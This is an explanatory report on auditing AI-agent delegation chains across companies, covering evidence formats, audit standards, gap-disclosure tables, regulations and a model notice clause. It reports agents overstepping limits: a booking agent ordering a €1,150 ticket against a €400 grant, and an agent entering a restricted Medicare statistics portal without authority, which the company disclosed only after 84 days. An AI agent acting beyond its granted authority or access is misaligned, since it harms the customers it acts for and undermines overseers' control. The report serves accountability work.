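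The most relevant experiment was the payment with the €500 limit. Three owners planned to combine a permit, a MachineMandate credential and a record of the action, each in a different format. On 24 July, Mih's slide listed the results as awaiting the owners' review. Three weeks later, Mih and colleagues reported that the run had produced no valid result. The participants had agreed to fix all the inputs beforehand, but no complete set was issued in time for the run planned for 23 July. Mih and colleagues claim no successful composition, and they class the rehearsals and self-checks separately. *Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects* (Lee, 2026) describes the permit format, and the draft's public page still labels the payment files "frozen pre-execution input, not a result".

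The authors deserve credit for publishing this. Fixing the inputs first prevents developers from adjusting the test until it succeeds, and counting a rehearsal as the result would have defeated that purpose. As a result, though, the example has no confirmed run. The trials of enforcement evidence used a virtual security chip, so they tested the software that checks such evidence but not the protection that a physical chip would give.

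In other trials, matching results meant less than they seemed to. Mih reports that two separately written methods of computing digests matched in less than half of the tests. The developers could trace every divergence to a stated rule, but some of the agreement depended on a condition that neither side had stated. In his example, one program applies only JCS and SHA-256. The other also leaves out certain fields, treats absent fields uniformly, and rejects fractional or extremely large numbers. They produce the same digest only when none of those extra rules affects the record. Two such programs could produce matching digests for a €390 ticket for months, and tests that used only whole euros would not reveal that at €389.50 one would compute a digest and the other would reject the record.

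Searches found no version of the composition draft after August, no later version of the conformance draft, and no later run. One of the formats has changed, however. On 24 November, Mih (2026) published the sixth revision of *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, his format for recording what an agent did. It now requires the signature to cover the raw 32 bytes of the record's identifier and forbids the text form, which removes one source of confusion. It accepts only records in format version 4, and it cannot be used to verify earlier records or records that use an abandoned way of computing digests. A company that adopted the format in the summer would have to keep the old specification and software with its archive, or an auditor may be unable to check the records years later. Mih also leaves the verifier to decide whether the signing key was authorised for the operator and the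 action, so step 3 remains the auditor's job.

### Would one format or one ledger be simpler?

Within a closed group, agreeing on one record format is probably better than joining different ones. Airlines and travel agencies that already share a rulebook could add a record format to it, and step 4 would become a plain comparison of digests. Mih makes a similar case for part of the problem. According to the IETF slides, all seven parties to the Vienna trial had separately invented rules for turning a record into bytes and an identifier. He proposed that the IETF standardise those rules and leave the content of the records open to competition. This would save real work, because seven formats make 21 pairs to reconcile.

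A common format would not remove the other steps, though. B and C could both fill in a field called "refundable" and mean different things by it, and the auditor would still have to accept three roots and look for missing records. Formats also change over time. The Agent Action Capsule has only one author, yet its November rules already exclude its earlier records. Any archive that spans several years will contain several versions, which the auditor has to treat as different formats.

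A shared ledger would help with other steps. If A, B and C had to enter every request and grant in one register before acting on it, the auditor could collect the records in one place, see their order and notice many of the gaps. The survey by Zhu and colleagues also describes programs on such a ledger that could enforce limits on delegation and hold the conditions for payment. They do not recommend moving all of an agent's work onto the ledger, and consider it more useful to ask which problems need shared verification. In Ana's case, a ledger that held both €400 and €1,150 would still need a rule that the second amount must not exceed the first, and another that C must refuse orders B had not entered. If the companies can agree on those two rules, they have solved most of the problem without the ledger.

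The authors' own interests are a more serious concern. The August draft leaves every question open to any suitable format, but its first examples come from the people who wrote it:

| Author | Affiliation | Own work that appears in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mih | Action State Group | The Agent Action Capsule, for what was done |
| Schrock | EMILIA Protocol | Receipts for human approval; the test cases |
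| Sokolov | Tyche Institute | MachineMandate, for permission; a method for evidence of enforcement |
| Sato | MyAuberge | An audit record that can supply part of the evidence of enforcement |
| Bu | Independent | A framework for reviewing how records identify the principal |

Three of Schrock's other drafts are also among the "normative" references, which a reader needs to apply the document. This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of neutrality between formats. Mih's proposal for common rules on bytes and identifiers likewise began in his own draft, as he told the meeting, and adopting it would give his format a head start.

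These interests don't invalidate the reasoning about digests or separate results. An auditor can follow the eight steps with records in any format and without any of these authors' products. The interests matter more for the evidence that the formats work together. The rule for making a test final requires two programs from different parties, but it would allow two of the five authors to confirm each other's work. A company choosing a format should ask for a report from someone who has no competing format.

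## Writing down what the evidence does not show

In the variant where Ana gets her €390 refundable ticket but B has deleted its records, every check the auditor can still make may pass. A report that lists those checks is accurate, but many readers will conclude from it that the whole purchase was authorised. The list omits the link inside B because no record of it remains to check.

A gap disclosure states which links in a chain the evidence does not establish, and why. Mih and colleagues acknowledge that registering records cannot show that nobody left anything out, and they leave that problem to disclosure rules and monitoring. Accountants and software suppliers have for years written disclosures about evidence held by other companies, and much of their practice can be reused for agents.

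### Included or carved out

A company that pays its staff through a payroll firm needs to know whether the firm's controls (the procedures that prevent or catch errors) work. The payroll firm hires one auditor and gives the report to all its customers' auditors, instead of letting each of them in to do their own checks. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022) reproduces ISAE 3402, the international standard for these reports, which covers controls that matter to the customers' financial reporting.

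The payroll firm may in turn rent its computers from a hosting company. ISAE 3402 allows two ways of dealing with such a subcontractor:

- Under the inclusive method, the payroll firm's description of its system and the auditor's tests both cover the hosting company's relevant controls.
- Under the carve-out method, both exclude those controls. The description still explains what the hosting company does, and the auditor still examines how the payroll firm monitors it.

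The report must name the method and, if it uses a carve-out, state that the auditor's procedures did not extend to the subcontractor. The same choice exists in SOC 2 reports, the American reports that customers often request on a supplier's security, according to *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports*, a guide by the accounting firm Schneider Downs.

The inclusive method is generally feasible only if the two companies are related or their contract provides for it. B might therefore use its trade contract with C to include C's controls in a report, but A has no contract with C. If A's report instead carves out B and B's report carves out C, both reports can be correct even though neither auditor has examined C.

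Several other rules in ISAE 3402 are useful for agents:

- If an auditor selects an item for testing and cannot test it by any suitable procedure, the item counts as a deviation, just as if the control had failed.
- The auditor reports whether the tests covered all items or a selection. Any deviations go into the report with their number and nature, even if the auditor concludes that the control objective was met.
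- If the system works only when customers do their part, the report says so and states that the auditor did not evaluate that part. A would have to disclose, for example, that it relies on Ana to read her booking confirmation.
- A company has no good reason to drop a control objective from the engagement because the result is likely to be bad. It may have one for changing from the inclusive method to a carve-out if it cannot arrange access to the subcontractor.

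A clean report under ISAE 3402 describes how controls worked over a period. It would not show that anyone authorised order 88 for Ana's €1,150 ticket.

### When the auditor cannot get the evidence

Group audits take a stricter approach. One auditor gives an opinion on the accounts of a parent company and all its subsidiaries, while other auditors, called component auditors, may do the work at the subsidiaries. Under the governing standard, ISA 600, the group auditor remains responsible for the whole opinion and may not refer to a component auditor in the report unless the law requires it. The revised standard applies to financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2023, according to *Introduction to International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) by the IAASB, the board that writes the international auditing standards.

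The group auditor therefore has no equivalent of a carve-out and must either obtain enough evidence about the subsidiary or change the opinion. One aim of the revision described in the IAASB's *Group Audits* was to clarify what to do when an auditor cannot get access to a subsidiary's managers, auditors or information. A parent company can usually order its subsidiary to give that access. Nobody has that power over A, B and C together, so Ana's auditor will be refused access more often than a group auditor.

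ISA 705, the standard on modified opinions, separates evidence of an error from a lack of evidence. The auditor also judges whether the effect is "pervasive", which roughly means too widespread or fundamental to treat as an exception.

| Auditor's position | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

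The rows separate failed checks from indeterminate ones. B's order for €1,150 on a €400 grant belongs in the first row, and the disputed telephone call in the second. The columns matter more when a company reports on many actions at once. An auditor who lacks evidence for 20 orders out of 10,000 can name them in the report as an exception, but one who lacks evidence for 3,000 may have no basis for any overall conclusion.

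### Known unknowns in software

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program, each of which may contain further components. The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) required authors to mark "known unknowns" by distinguishing components that had no further components from those whose contents the author didn't know. Readers were to assume the data were incomplete unless the author explicitly stated otherwise.

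On 29 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies replaced this guidance with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. Under the new guidance, SBOM authors should state whether missing information is unknown to them or withheld, because organisations had found the earlier wording ambiguous. Recipients should have a way to ask about redacted security information, and they may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data about a component.

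This distinction matters for B, which supplied no evidence that its system had applied a price check to order 88. If B never recorded the check, it needs better logging. If it has the record and won't release it, an auditor bound by confidentiality might be allowed to see it. The auditor usually can't tell which is true, so B should have to say which in a signed statement. A false statement would then count against B if the record were found later.

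The 2026 version of this element omits the 2021 assumption that data are incomplete by default. CISA now expects an SBOM to list every component at every level, so that a recipient can conclude that the software does not contain any unlisted component. That is reasonable for a finished program, which its maker can scan, but no company can scan a delegation chain that runs through other companies' systems. The 2021 default is therefore better for agents, and a link should count as unsupported until someone has stated that they checked it and how.

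### Chains that form at run time

A payroll firm can carve out its hosting company by name because it knows the company before the year begins. B's agent, however, may choose an airline at 10:04 that B has never dealt with and not use it again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments without a central authority. A carve-out by name can still work in the second setting, where the rules identify the members, but not in the third, where nobody can list the organisations in advance.

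The software therefore has to produce the disclosure when the agent acts, from the results of the checks it has just made or failed to make. The company can later total these entries by kind of counterparty, such as "airlines that we reach with an API key". B also has no time to read a new airline's assurance report before a purchase, even if one exists, so at run time it can monitor only what its software can verify in a few seconds.

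A yearly review is also too slow. ISAE 3402 requires auditors to warn readers about projecting their findings into later periods. For agents, that warning applies within days, because a new model or a change in a partner's form can create a gap overnight. CISA recognises a similar problem with cloud software, which changes so often that sending an SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer.

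Agents are easier to audit in one respect, because software can run the same check on all 10,000 actions a company's agents took and count the failures exactly. Auditors often sample because checking every item by hand costs too much.

### What to put in a disclosure

Each entry describes one gap and needs seven fields:

| Field | What to write |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The two parties or kinds of party, and the direction of the request; for a gap inside one company, the two events that the evidence fails to connect |
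| Trust roots | The root on each side, and whether the checker accepts it |
| Unanswered question | Which of the auditor's six questions the evidence leaves open |
| Cause | One or more of the seven causes listed below |
| Share affected | The number of actions with this gap, the total number of actions, and the period |
| Compensating control | Whatever reduces the harm, and what it does not establish |
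| Owner and review date | A role with the power to close the gap, and the date on which the entry lapses unless someone renews it |

The six questions are the ones listed at the start for Ana's ticket. They begin with which agent acted and end with whether an outsider can check the answers.

A fixed list of causes lets a reader add up entries from different companies. Naming the cause also points to a remedy, which a phrase such as "limited third-party evidence" does not.

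| Cause | When to use it | What might close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Root not accepted | The signature is valid, but the checker has no reason to trust the authority behind it | A common federation, or a contract that names the keys |
| Scope not translated | Nobody has agreed how one side's terms correspond to the other's | A signed table of equivalents |
| Record missing | Nobody has the record, or nobody ever made it | Better logging, or a signed acknowledgement from the other side |
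| Record withheld | Someone has the record and will not disclose it | Disclosure of selected fields, or a confidential review |
| Revocation state stale | The checker's information about withdrawn grants or keys is too old | More frequent updates, or shorter grants |
| Self-attested only | Only the party whose conduct is in question vouches for the record | A record from the counterparty |
| Ambient authority possible | The agent could have acted without using the grant | Removing its other access, or a receiver that refuses orders without a grant |

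Aoki's draft has a smaller version of this. For each missing item, a verifier reports the type of evidence and can add its relation to the other evidence, the role of the party expected to issue it, and a message. Readers can use the role to work out whom to ask. The draft has no separate field for the cause or the number of actions affected, so both would have to go into the message, where software cannot easily count them.

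### Three entries for Ana's ticket

For the €1,150 ticket, C would write the first entry below and B would write the other two. The quantities are invented and cover one quarter. C's figure assumes 40 sales a week to B.

| Field | B's order to C | A's request and order 88 | The telephone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | B to C | Inside B, between receiving the request and placing the order | Ana to B, bypassing A |
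| Trust roots | B's identity provider; the airlines' authority, which certified the trade-account key and which C accepts | B's identity provider only | None for Ana; B's identity provider |
| Unanswered question | From whom B's authority came, and for which principal | Whether an outsider can check the connection | What authority B's agent held at 10:05 |
| Cause | Ambient authority possible | Self-attested only | Record missing; self-attested only |
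| Share affected | 520 of 520 orders | 180,000 of 180,000 bookings | 1,260 of 180,000 bookings |
| Compensating control | A limit of €5,000 per ticket, which caps the loss but does not show the customer's consent | None | None |
| Owner and review date | C's head of agency sales, 31 March | B's head of engineering, 31 March | B's head of customer service, 31 January |

The first column shows that every order B placed with C had the same gap as the one in Ana's dispute. C could have reported this gap before anyone complained. A's staff would then have known that a €400 limit never reached the airline, and might have required B to forward it.

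The €5,000 limit reduces the loss from a wrong purchase, but the first entry is still not a pass because C doesn't know on whose behalf B is buying. The field is therefore for recording what the control does not establish. Otherwise a company could list its insurance policy and treat the gap as closed.

B attests to these entries itself and may leave out gaps that embarrass it. Under ISAE 3402, a company has to confirm in writing that it has given the auditor all the relevant information and access it agreed to provide. If it refuses, the auditor must decline to give an opinion. B could similarly sign a statement that its disclosure lists every gap it knows of. Having both sides of a boundary report on it separately is better protection. If C reports the trade account as a gap and B doesn't mention it, A knows to ask B about it.

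Attackers can also use a detailed disclosure to work out where to look, and competitors can use it to learn who does business with whom. Aoki warns that connections between statements can reveal suppliers and customers, and wants verifiers to return no more connections than the requester asked for. Reports under ISAE 3402 are intended only for customers and their auditors. A company could publish the causes and shares but show the named boundaries only to its counterparties and their auditors. Withholding the shares as well would defeat the purpose of the disclosure.

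### Counting 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents carried out 10,000 actions across organisational boundaries in a quarter. Both sides kept a record of 9,200 of them. For 6,900 of those, someone also checked the translation of the grant from one company's terms to the other's. Assume all other checks passed for these 6,900.

| Actions | Number | Share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| All actions across a boundary | 10,000 | 100% |
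| Records on both sides | 9,200 | 92% |
| Records on both sides and a checked translation | 6,900 | 69% |

The evidence therefore supports 69% of the actions from end to end. The 92% figure is correct for record-keeping, but for 2,300 of those actions nobody can tell whether what the receiver called "flexible" stayed within what the sender called "refundable". The gap disclosure should account for all 3,100 unsupported actions, 800 because records are missing and 2,300 because there is no translation between the two sides' terms.

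In general, if N is the number of actions and Sᵢ is the set of actions that pass required check i, then

coverage = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₖ| / N.

The company has to count the actions that pass every check action by action, because the separate pass rates do not determine that number. If 92% of actions have records on both sides and 75% have a checked translation, the share that meets both conditions could be anything from 67% (92 + 75 − 100) to 75%. If five checks each pass for 95% of actions, the share that passes all five could be as low as 75%.

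An action may have several gaps. To keep the totals right, the company can list every cause but count the action only once, under whichever failed check comes first in a fixed order. Changing the order between reports will also change how important each cause appears.

Counting actions also gives a fare enquiry the same weight as a business-class ticket. If the 6,900 supported actions are worth €100 each on average and the other 3,100 are worth €1,000 each, the evidence supports 69% of the actions but only 18% of the value (€690,000 out of €3,790,000). A company whose agents spend money should report both percentages.

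If an auditor can examine only a sample, the rule about untestable items affects the reported support rate. Suppose that, out of 200 actions chosen at random, 138 are supported, 46 lack a checked translation and 16 lack a record on one side. Counting all 200 gives a rate of 69%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. An auditor who excluded the 16 as untestable would report 138 out of 184, or 75%.

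### How a disclosure can hide a gap

Boilerplate is the easiest way to write about missing evidence without disclosing anything. "Evidence may be incomplete where third-party systems are involved" would be true of nearly any company in any quarter, even if the number of unsupported actions doubled. A reader can test such a sentence by asking what would have to change at the company to make it false. If no change would, the sentence gives no information about the company. Identical wording beside different figures in two successive reports suggests that nobody reviewed the text, as does a review date that has passed without a new entry.

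A company can also choose the denominator. All four figures below come from the same 10,000 actions. For the third, the company marked 1,500 of the untranslated actions "not applicable" because no table of equivalents existed for that partner.

| Reported figure | Calculation | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "92% recorded by both parties" | 9,200 / 10,000 | Whether anyone checked the translation |
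| "75% of fully recorded actions supported" | 6,900 / 9,200 | 800 actions without both records |
| "90% of applicable actions supported" | 6,900 / 7,700 | Those 800, and 1,500 marked "not applicable" |
| "69% of all actions supported" | 6,900 / 10,000 | No action in the count |

A reader should look for the number of actions behind every percentage and check that the supported, unsupported and excluded actions add up to the total. If the report gives only percentages, the reader should ask for the counts. The reader should also compare the list of boundaries with the one in the previous report. A partner that disappears from the list just as its figures were getting worse may have been dropped for that reason. Under ISAE 3402, auditors should question this kind of change in scope.

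"Not applicable" is the right label when a check does not apply, for example when a fare enquiry has no human approval on record, but it is wrong when the check matters and nobody could perform it. Under ISAE 3402, the auditor replaces an item to which the test does not apply, but counts an item that cannot be tested as a deviation. For an agent's action, the reader can ask whether the missing evidence might have shown a breach. A translation of "refundable" might have, so its absence belongs under "scope not translated". It also helps if the company has to write the rules for "not applicable" before the period starts and report how many actions it excluded under each rule.

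Even the total of 10,000 may be too low, because it omits actions that neither side recorded. The company should therefore take the total from a source outside its audit software, such as invoices or card payments. If invoices show 10,400 transactions of the same kind, the evidence supports 66% of them, and another 400 need an entry under "record missing".

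## Requiring organisations to disclose the gaps

B has little reason to volunteer that its own word is the only evidence for its bookings, since a rival that says nothing will look safer. Unless disclosure is required, the companies with the worst evidence are likely to disclose the least. Searches up to late November 2026 found no statute, regulation or official guidance that explicitly requires organisations to disclose the gaps in a delegation chain. Some binding rules come close by requiring logs, audit rights or incident notices, but most government publications about agents are only advisory. For now, a company that wants its partners to disclose gaps has to require it by contract.

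### Contracts and procurement

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. A has one with B, and B has one with C, so A can learn how C treats its orders only if B promises to obtain the same terms from C. Lawyers call such a promise a flow-down clause. Four kinds of term matter most:

- **Audit rights.** A typical clause lets the customer's auditor inspect "relevant records" on notice. It doesn't oblige B to create any records, so the contract should name them: the request B received, the order it placed, and the entry that connects the two.
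- **Record sharing.** B hands over the records of a disputed action within a fixed time, such as five working days, and keeps them for as long as a dispute can arise.
- **Notice periods.** B gives 30 days' notice of a planned change that could open a gap, such as a new booking form without a "refundable" field.
- **Refusal.** B may not pass a task to an organisation whose gaps it has not disclosed, and A may reject any result that came through one.

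Only the right of refusal can stop a bad purchase before it happens. The other terms help A find out what went wrong.

Large buyers can make these terms a condition of bidding for their business. A government department that buys travel for thousands of staff could probably get B to accept them, and B might then find it easier to offer them to everyone. A small customer usually has to accept B's standard terms, and Ana has to accept A's. Some buyers ask instead for certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Zuplo, which sells software for controlling agents' access, points out that this is a governance standard, not a technical control. A could not learn from the certificate alone whether C ever sees a customer's limit.

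### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness. Booking flights is not on the list, so these duties would not apply to Ana's ticket, but they would apply if an employer's recruitment agent sent candidates to an outside agency's screening agent. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

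| Article | Whom it binds | What it demands | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, through the design of the system | Automatic recording of events, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation | It does not list grants of authority among the events |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping those logs for at least six months | Only logs under the provider's control |
| 26 | Deployer | Keeping the logs for at least six months, monitoring the system and reporting serious incidents | Only logs under the deployer's control |
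| 25(4) | Provider and its suppliers | A written agreement on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply | Suppliers of tools, services or components used in the system |

The retention duty requires companies to keep only the logs "under their control", so the employer keeps its half of the exchange and the agency, if it is bound at all, keeps its own. Neither has to record that the other half is missing. Six months is also short. If a candidate is rejected in March and complains in October, both companies may have lawfully deleted their logs by then, although other laws or the purpose of the system may require them to keep the logs longer.

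Article 25(4) comes closest to covering a chain across organisations. If the employer's software calls the screening agent as a service, the agency could count as a supplier and would need a written agreement. It is unclear how far this covers agents that only exchange requests, and organisations have no time to write an agreement when a chain forms in a few seconds.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, a provider or deployer that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever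 is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

### DORA and outsourced technology

Financial firms already face stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment firms and others. Each must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit, and require the supplier to report developments that could materially affect the service. Before signing, a firm must consider the risks of long subcontracting chains.

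DORA follows responsibility through several companies, but along the supply chain rather than the delegation chain. A bank's register can show that the bank uses supplier X and that X uses Y, but not whether a customer authorised the payment that Y's agent made at 10:05. DORA also defines a technology service as one provided "on an ongoing basis", which probably excludes a single exchange with a stranger's agent.

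In the flight case, Ana's bank only processed a card charge, so its DORA duties do not extend to A, B or C. If the bank offered A's agent in its own app, A would probably be one of its technology suppliers. Depending on how important the service was, the bank might then have to secure the right to audit A, and it would have good reason to ask what A could prove about B.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on agents' identity and authority through its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked how agents could keep tamper-proof, verifiable logs of their actions, and how to connect those actions to a human's authorisation. These questions cover much of what Ana's auditor needs, but the paper limits the initial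 project to uses inside enterprises, where an organisation can keep more control, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

NIST's Ryan Galluzzo told a conference that the centre had received about 650 responses by email, as reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The centre then decided to look at consumer uses as well, which brings the project closer to Ana's case but does not by itself bring in agents run by strangers. According to the same article, the market still has to work out what evidence to require and when.

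NIST has since published two posts on the subject. One of them, *Back to the Future*, published in August, criticised giving agents a person's own credentials because this creates gaps in accountability, especially for financial transactions. It also cautioned against over-relying on human approval, because people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A record of Ana's approval therefore gives an auditor weaker evidence of what she wanted. A reader from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, commented that when agents from several organisations work together, each relying party inherits the others' dependencies. NIST has not endorsed the comment.

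*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's article *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the ten tenets include making each agent traceable to whoever launched it and recording its actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The article mentions no requirement to disclose which tenets a system fails to meet.

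The project is to end in a practice guide with worked examples, which will be advice. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* announces a summary of the responses and invites further comments on a rolling basis, so there is still time to ask for gap disclosure in the guide. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.)

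On 1 May, six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance (CISA, 2026) for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the agencies ask organisations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" and to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. In an example that Zuplo quotes, an agent with too many privileges acts under a trusted identity, and the audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". C's log of the €1,150 sale would look legitimate in the same way. The guidance is not binding, but a buyer can copy its recommendations into a contract.

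The Australian government's August report on multi-agent systems has even less legal force. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the industry department, makes no policy recommendations and notes that its publication does not commit the government to anything. It is useful to lawmakers because it analyses who can act on each risk. It finds that as agents cross more boundaries, the company that runs them can apply fewer of the available controls, and that neither single organisations nor voluntary groups can close some of the resulting gaps. Anyone arguing for a statutory duty can cite that finding.

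Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit what agents can access, keep named people accountable, monitor agents after deployment and agree responsibilities with outside suppliers by contract. Those contracts are a natural place for a disclosure term.

Short additions would make most of these texts cover gaps. The wording below is a suggestion, not part of any of them.

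| Text | Force | Suggested addition |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | If a log needed to trace an action to its authorisation is outside their control, providers and deployers shall record which log is missing, who holds it and why. |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | As above | The agreement shall list the steps for which the supplier cannot provide evidence of authority. |
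| DORA, register of contracts | Binding on financial firms now | The register shall show which services let agents act for customers, and for what share of those actions the firm lacks verifiable evidence of authority. |
| NIST's planned practice guide | Advice | Organisations should tell counterparties which tenets their systems do not meet at a shared boundary. |
| The six agencies' guidance | Advice | Operators should state which links in a delegation chain their logs cannot establish. |
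| Singapore's framework | Advice | Contracts with outside parties should require each side to disclose missing evidence and its cause. |

### What a notice duty would have changed at Medicare

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian public health data got into a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had given the agent authority over the portal, so the case did not involve a disputed delegation, but its dates show how much a duty to give notice can achieve.

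EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the Prime Minister dated the access to 18 June and that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the rest from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had logged the incident internally by 12 August. It emailed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access (83 by the Australian date of 19 June). Officials saw the email on 11 September, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

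The table applies some common deadlines to those dates. DORA gives financial firms at most 24 hours to report a major incident after becoming aware of it. The EU's data protection law allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach, and the AI Act generally allows 15 days to report a serious incident. None of these rules governed the Medicare case, so only the lengths of the deadlines matter here.

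| Deadline | Latest date for notice | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 70 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 58 |
| 24 hours from discovery | 13 August | 56 |

Even the strictest deadline, 24 hours, would have left a delay of 56 days, because 55 had passed by the time OpenAI logged the incident. A 15-day deadline would have added only two weeks. To shorten the whole delay, a rule therefore has to require companies to review what their agents did. If OpenAI had reviewed its agents' activity every week and caught the access, a 72-hour deadline would have required a notice by 28 June.

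It also matters who receives the disclosure. OpenAI wrote to a low-level public inbox, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That would have satisfied a duty to notify "the government", but not a duty to notify a named office that must acknowledge receipt.

In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. They include mandatory, time-bound reporting of breaches and other harm caused by AI, with some protection from penalties for companies that report in time. The reporting deadline is undecided. The government also plans a new regulator and will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent such conduct. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí,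 reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, citing Reuters, reports that the government wants to introduce a bill in parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting duty and acknowledged that giving notice is currently voluntary.

The Australian duty would cover cyber incidents and AI systems that do not behave as intended. B's agent arguably did not behave as intended when it ordered a ticket at almost three times Ana's limit. But an incident rule does not cover the underlying gap, which is that C never sees any customer's limit. The same gap existed in the hundreds of orders that went well, where there was no incident to report. To cover such gaps, the Australian standards would also need to require companies to state regularly what they cannot prove. Each incident report should list the agent's actions that the company cannot reconstruct.

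### A model clause

Companies could adopt the following clause now, and a regulator could adapt it into a rule.

1. **Trigger.** A party gives notice if its agents send or receive requests across a boundary with another organisation and it cannot show an outsider the authority for those requests, or has not checked whether it can. It also gives notice if it discovers that one of its agents acted outside its authority.
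2. **Content.** The notice describes each gap using the seven disclosure fields, from the boundary to the owner and review date.
3. **Recipient.** The notice goes to a named role at the organisation on the other side of the boundary, and to any regulator or auditor named in the contract. The recipient acknowledges it within one working day, and otherwise the sender uses a second named contact. A party that receives a notice passes it on to any organisation or customer on whose authority it acts.
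4. **Deadline.** For known gaps, notice comes before the first affected action and again every quarter. If software detects a gap during a task, the notice travels with the request. In all other cases the deadline is 72 hours from discovery. Each party reviews its agents' records at least weekly, and it counts as having discovered whatever a proper review would have shown.
5. **Sanction.** A party that fails to give notice may not use its own unsupported records to prove authority for the affected actions. It bears the resulting loss unless other evidence proves that authority. The other party may refuse further requests of the same kind. A notice is not an admission of fault, and it does not excuse an action outside a grant.
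6. **Onward requests.** A party that passes a task to an organisation that has not accepted this clause says so before that organisation acts.

Suppose A had agreed to this clause with B, and B had agreed to it with C. A's terms with Ana include a matching promise to pass on notices.

| Company | Notice it owes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| C | It tells B that orders on the trade account arrive without the customer's grant | B has to tell A, so A knows before the first booking that C will not see the €400 limit |
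| B | It tells A that only B's records connect A's requests to B's orders, and that staff do not record telephone calls | A can ask for a signed record from C, or forbid changes by telephone |
| A | It passes both notices to Ana in plain words | Ana can ask to approve the final price herself |

If B had said nothing, it could not use its own note of the call to prove that Ana accepted the higher fare. There is no other evidence of the call, so B would bear the loss on the €1,150 ticket. If B had given proper notice, it could still argue that the call took place, and a court would decide. B could still lose, because its order was outside A's grant and Ana denies the call.

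C would probably lose less by staying silent. B already knew how its own trade account worked, so it could hardly blame its loss on C's failure to explain the account. A needed the information, but it has no contract with C.

The clause's main weakness is that A depends on B to forward C's notice, although B may have the most to lose from it. C can't write to A directly, because B's order doesn't mention A. A statute could solve this by requiring C to file its notice with a regulator or industry register that A can search.

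The clause also does little when B's agent finds an airline at 10:04 that it has never dealt with, because that airline has not accepted any terms. Paragraph 6 requires B to disclose this, but the notice helps only if A's software can read it and has an instruction for that case, such as refusing any purchase above €100. B could also send a false notice. If C files its own notice, A or an auditor can at least compare the two.

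### Public or confidential disclosure

The main argument for publication is that it would help people like Ana, who cannot negotiate for information and would not know which company to ask. Journalists and researchers could compare companies, and a travel agency with a low share of supported bookings would have a reason to improve. A regulator might never read confidential reports. Secrecy may also protect little, because an attacker can often discover a weak check by trying it.

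Disclosing gaps can still help attackers. From the sentence "C accepts orders up to €5,000 on B's trade account without any evidence from the customer", a thief learns which key to steal and how much to spend. B cannot fix the problem alone, so the weakness might remain open for months after publication. Companies also tend to write notices vaguely when they know their rivals will read them, which makes the notices less useful to A.

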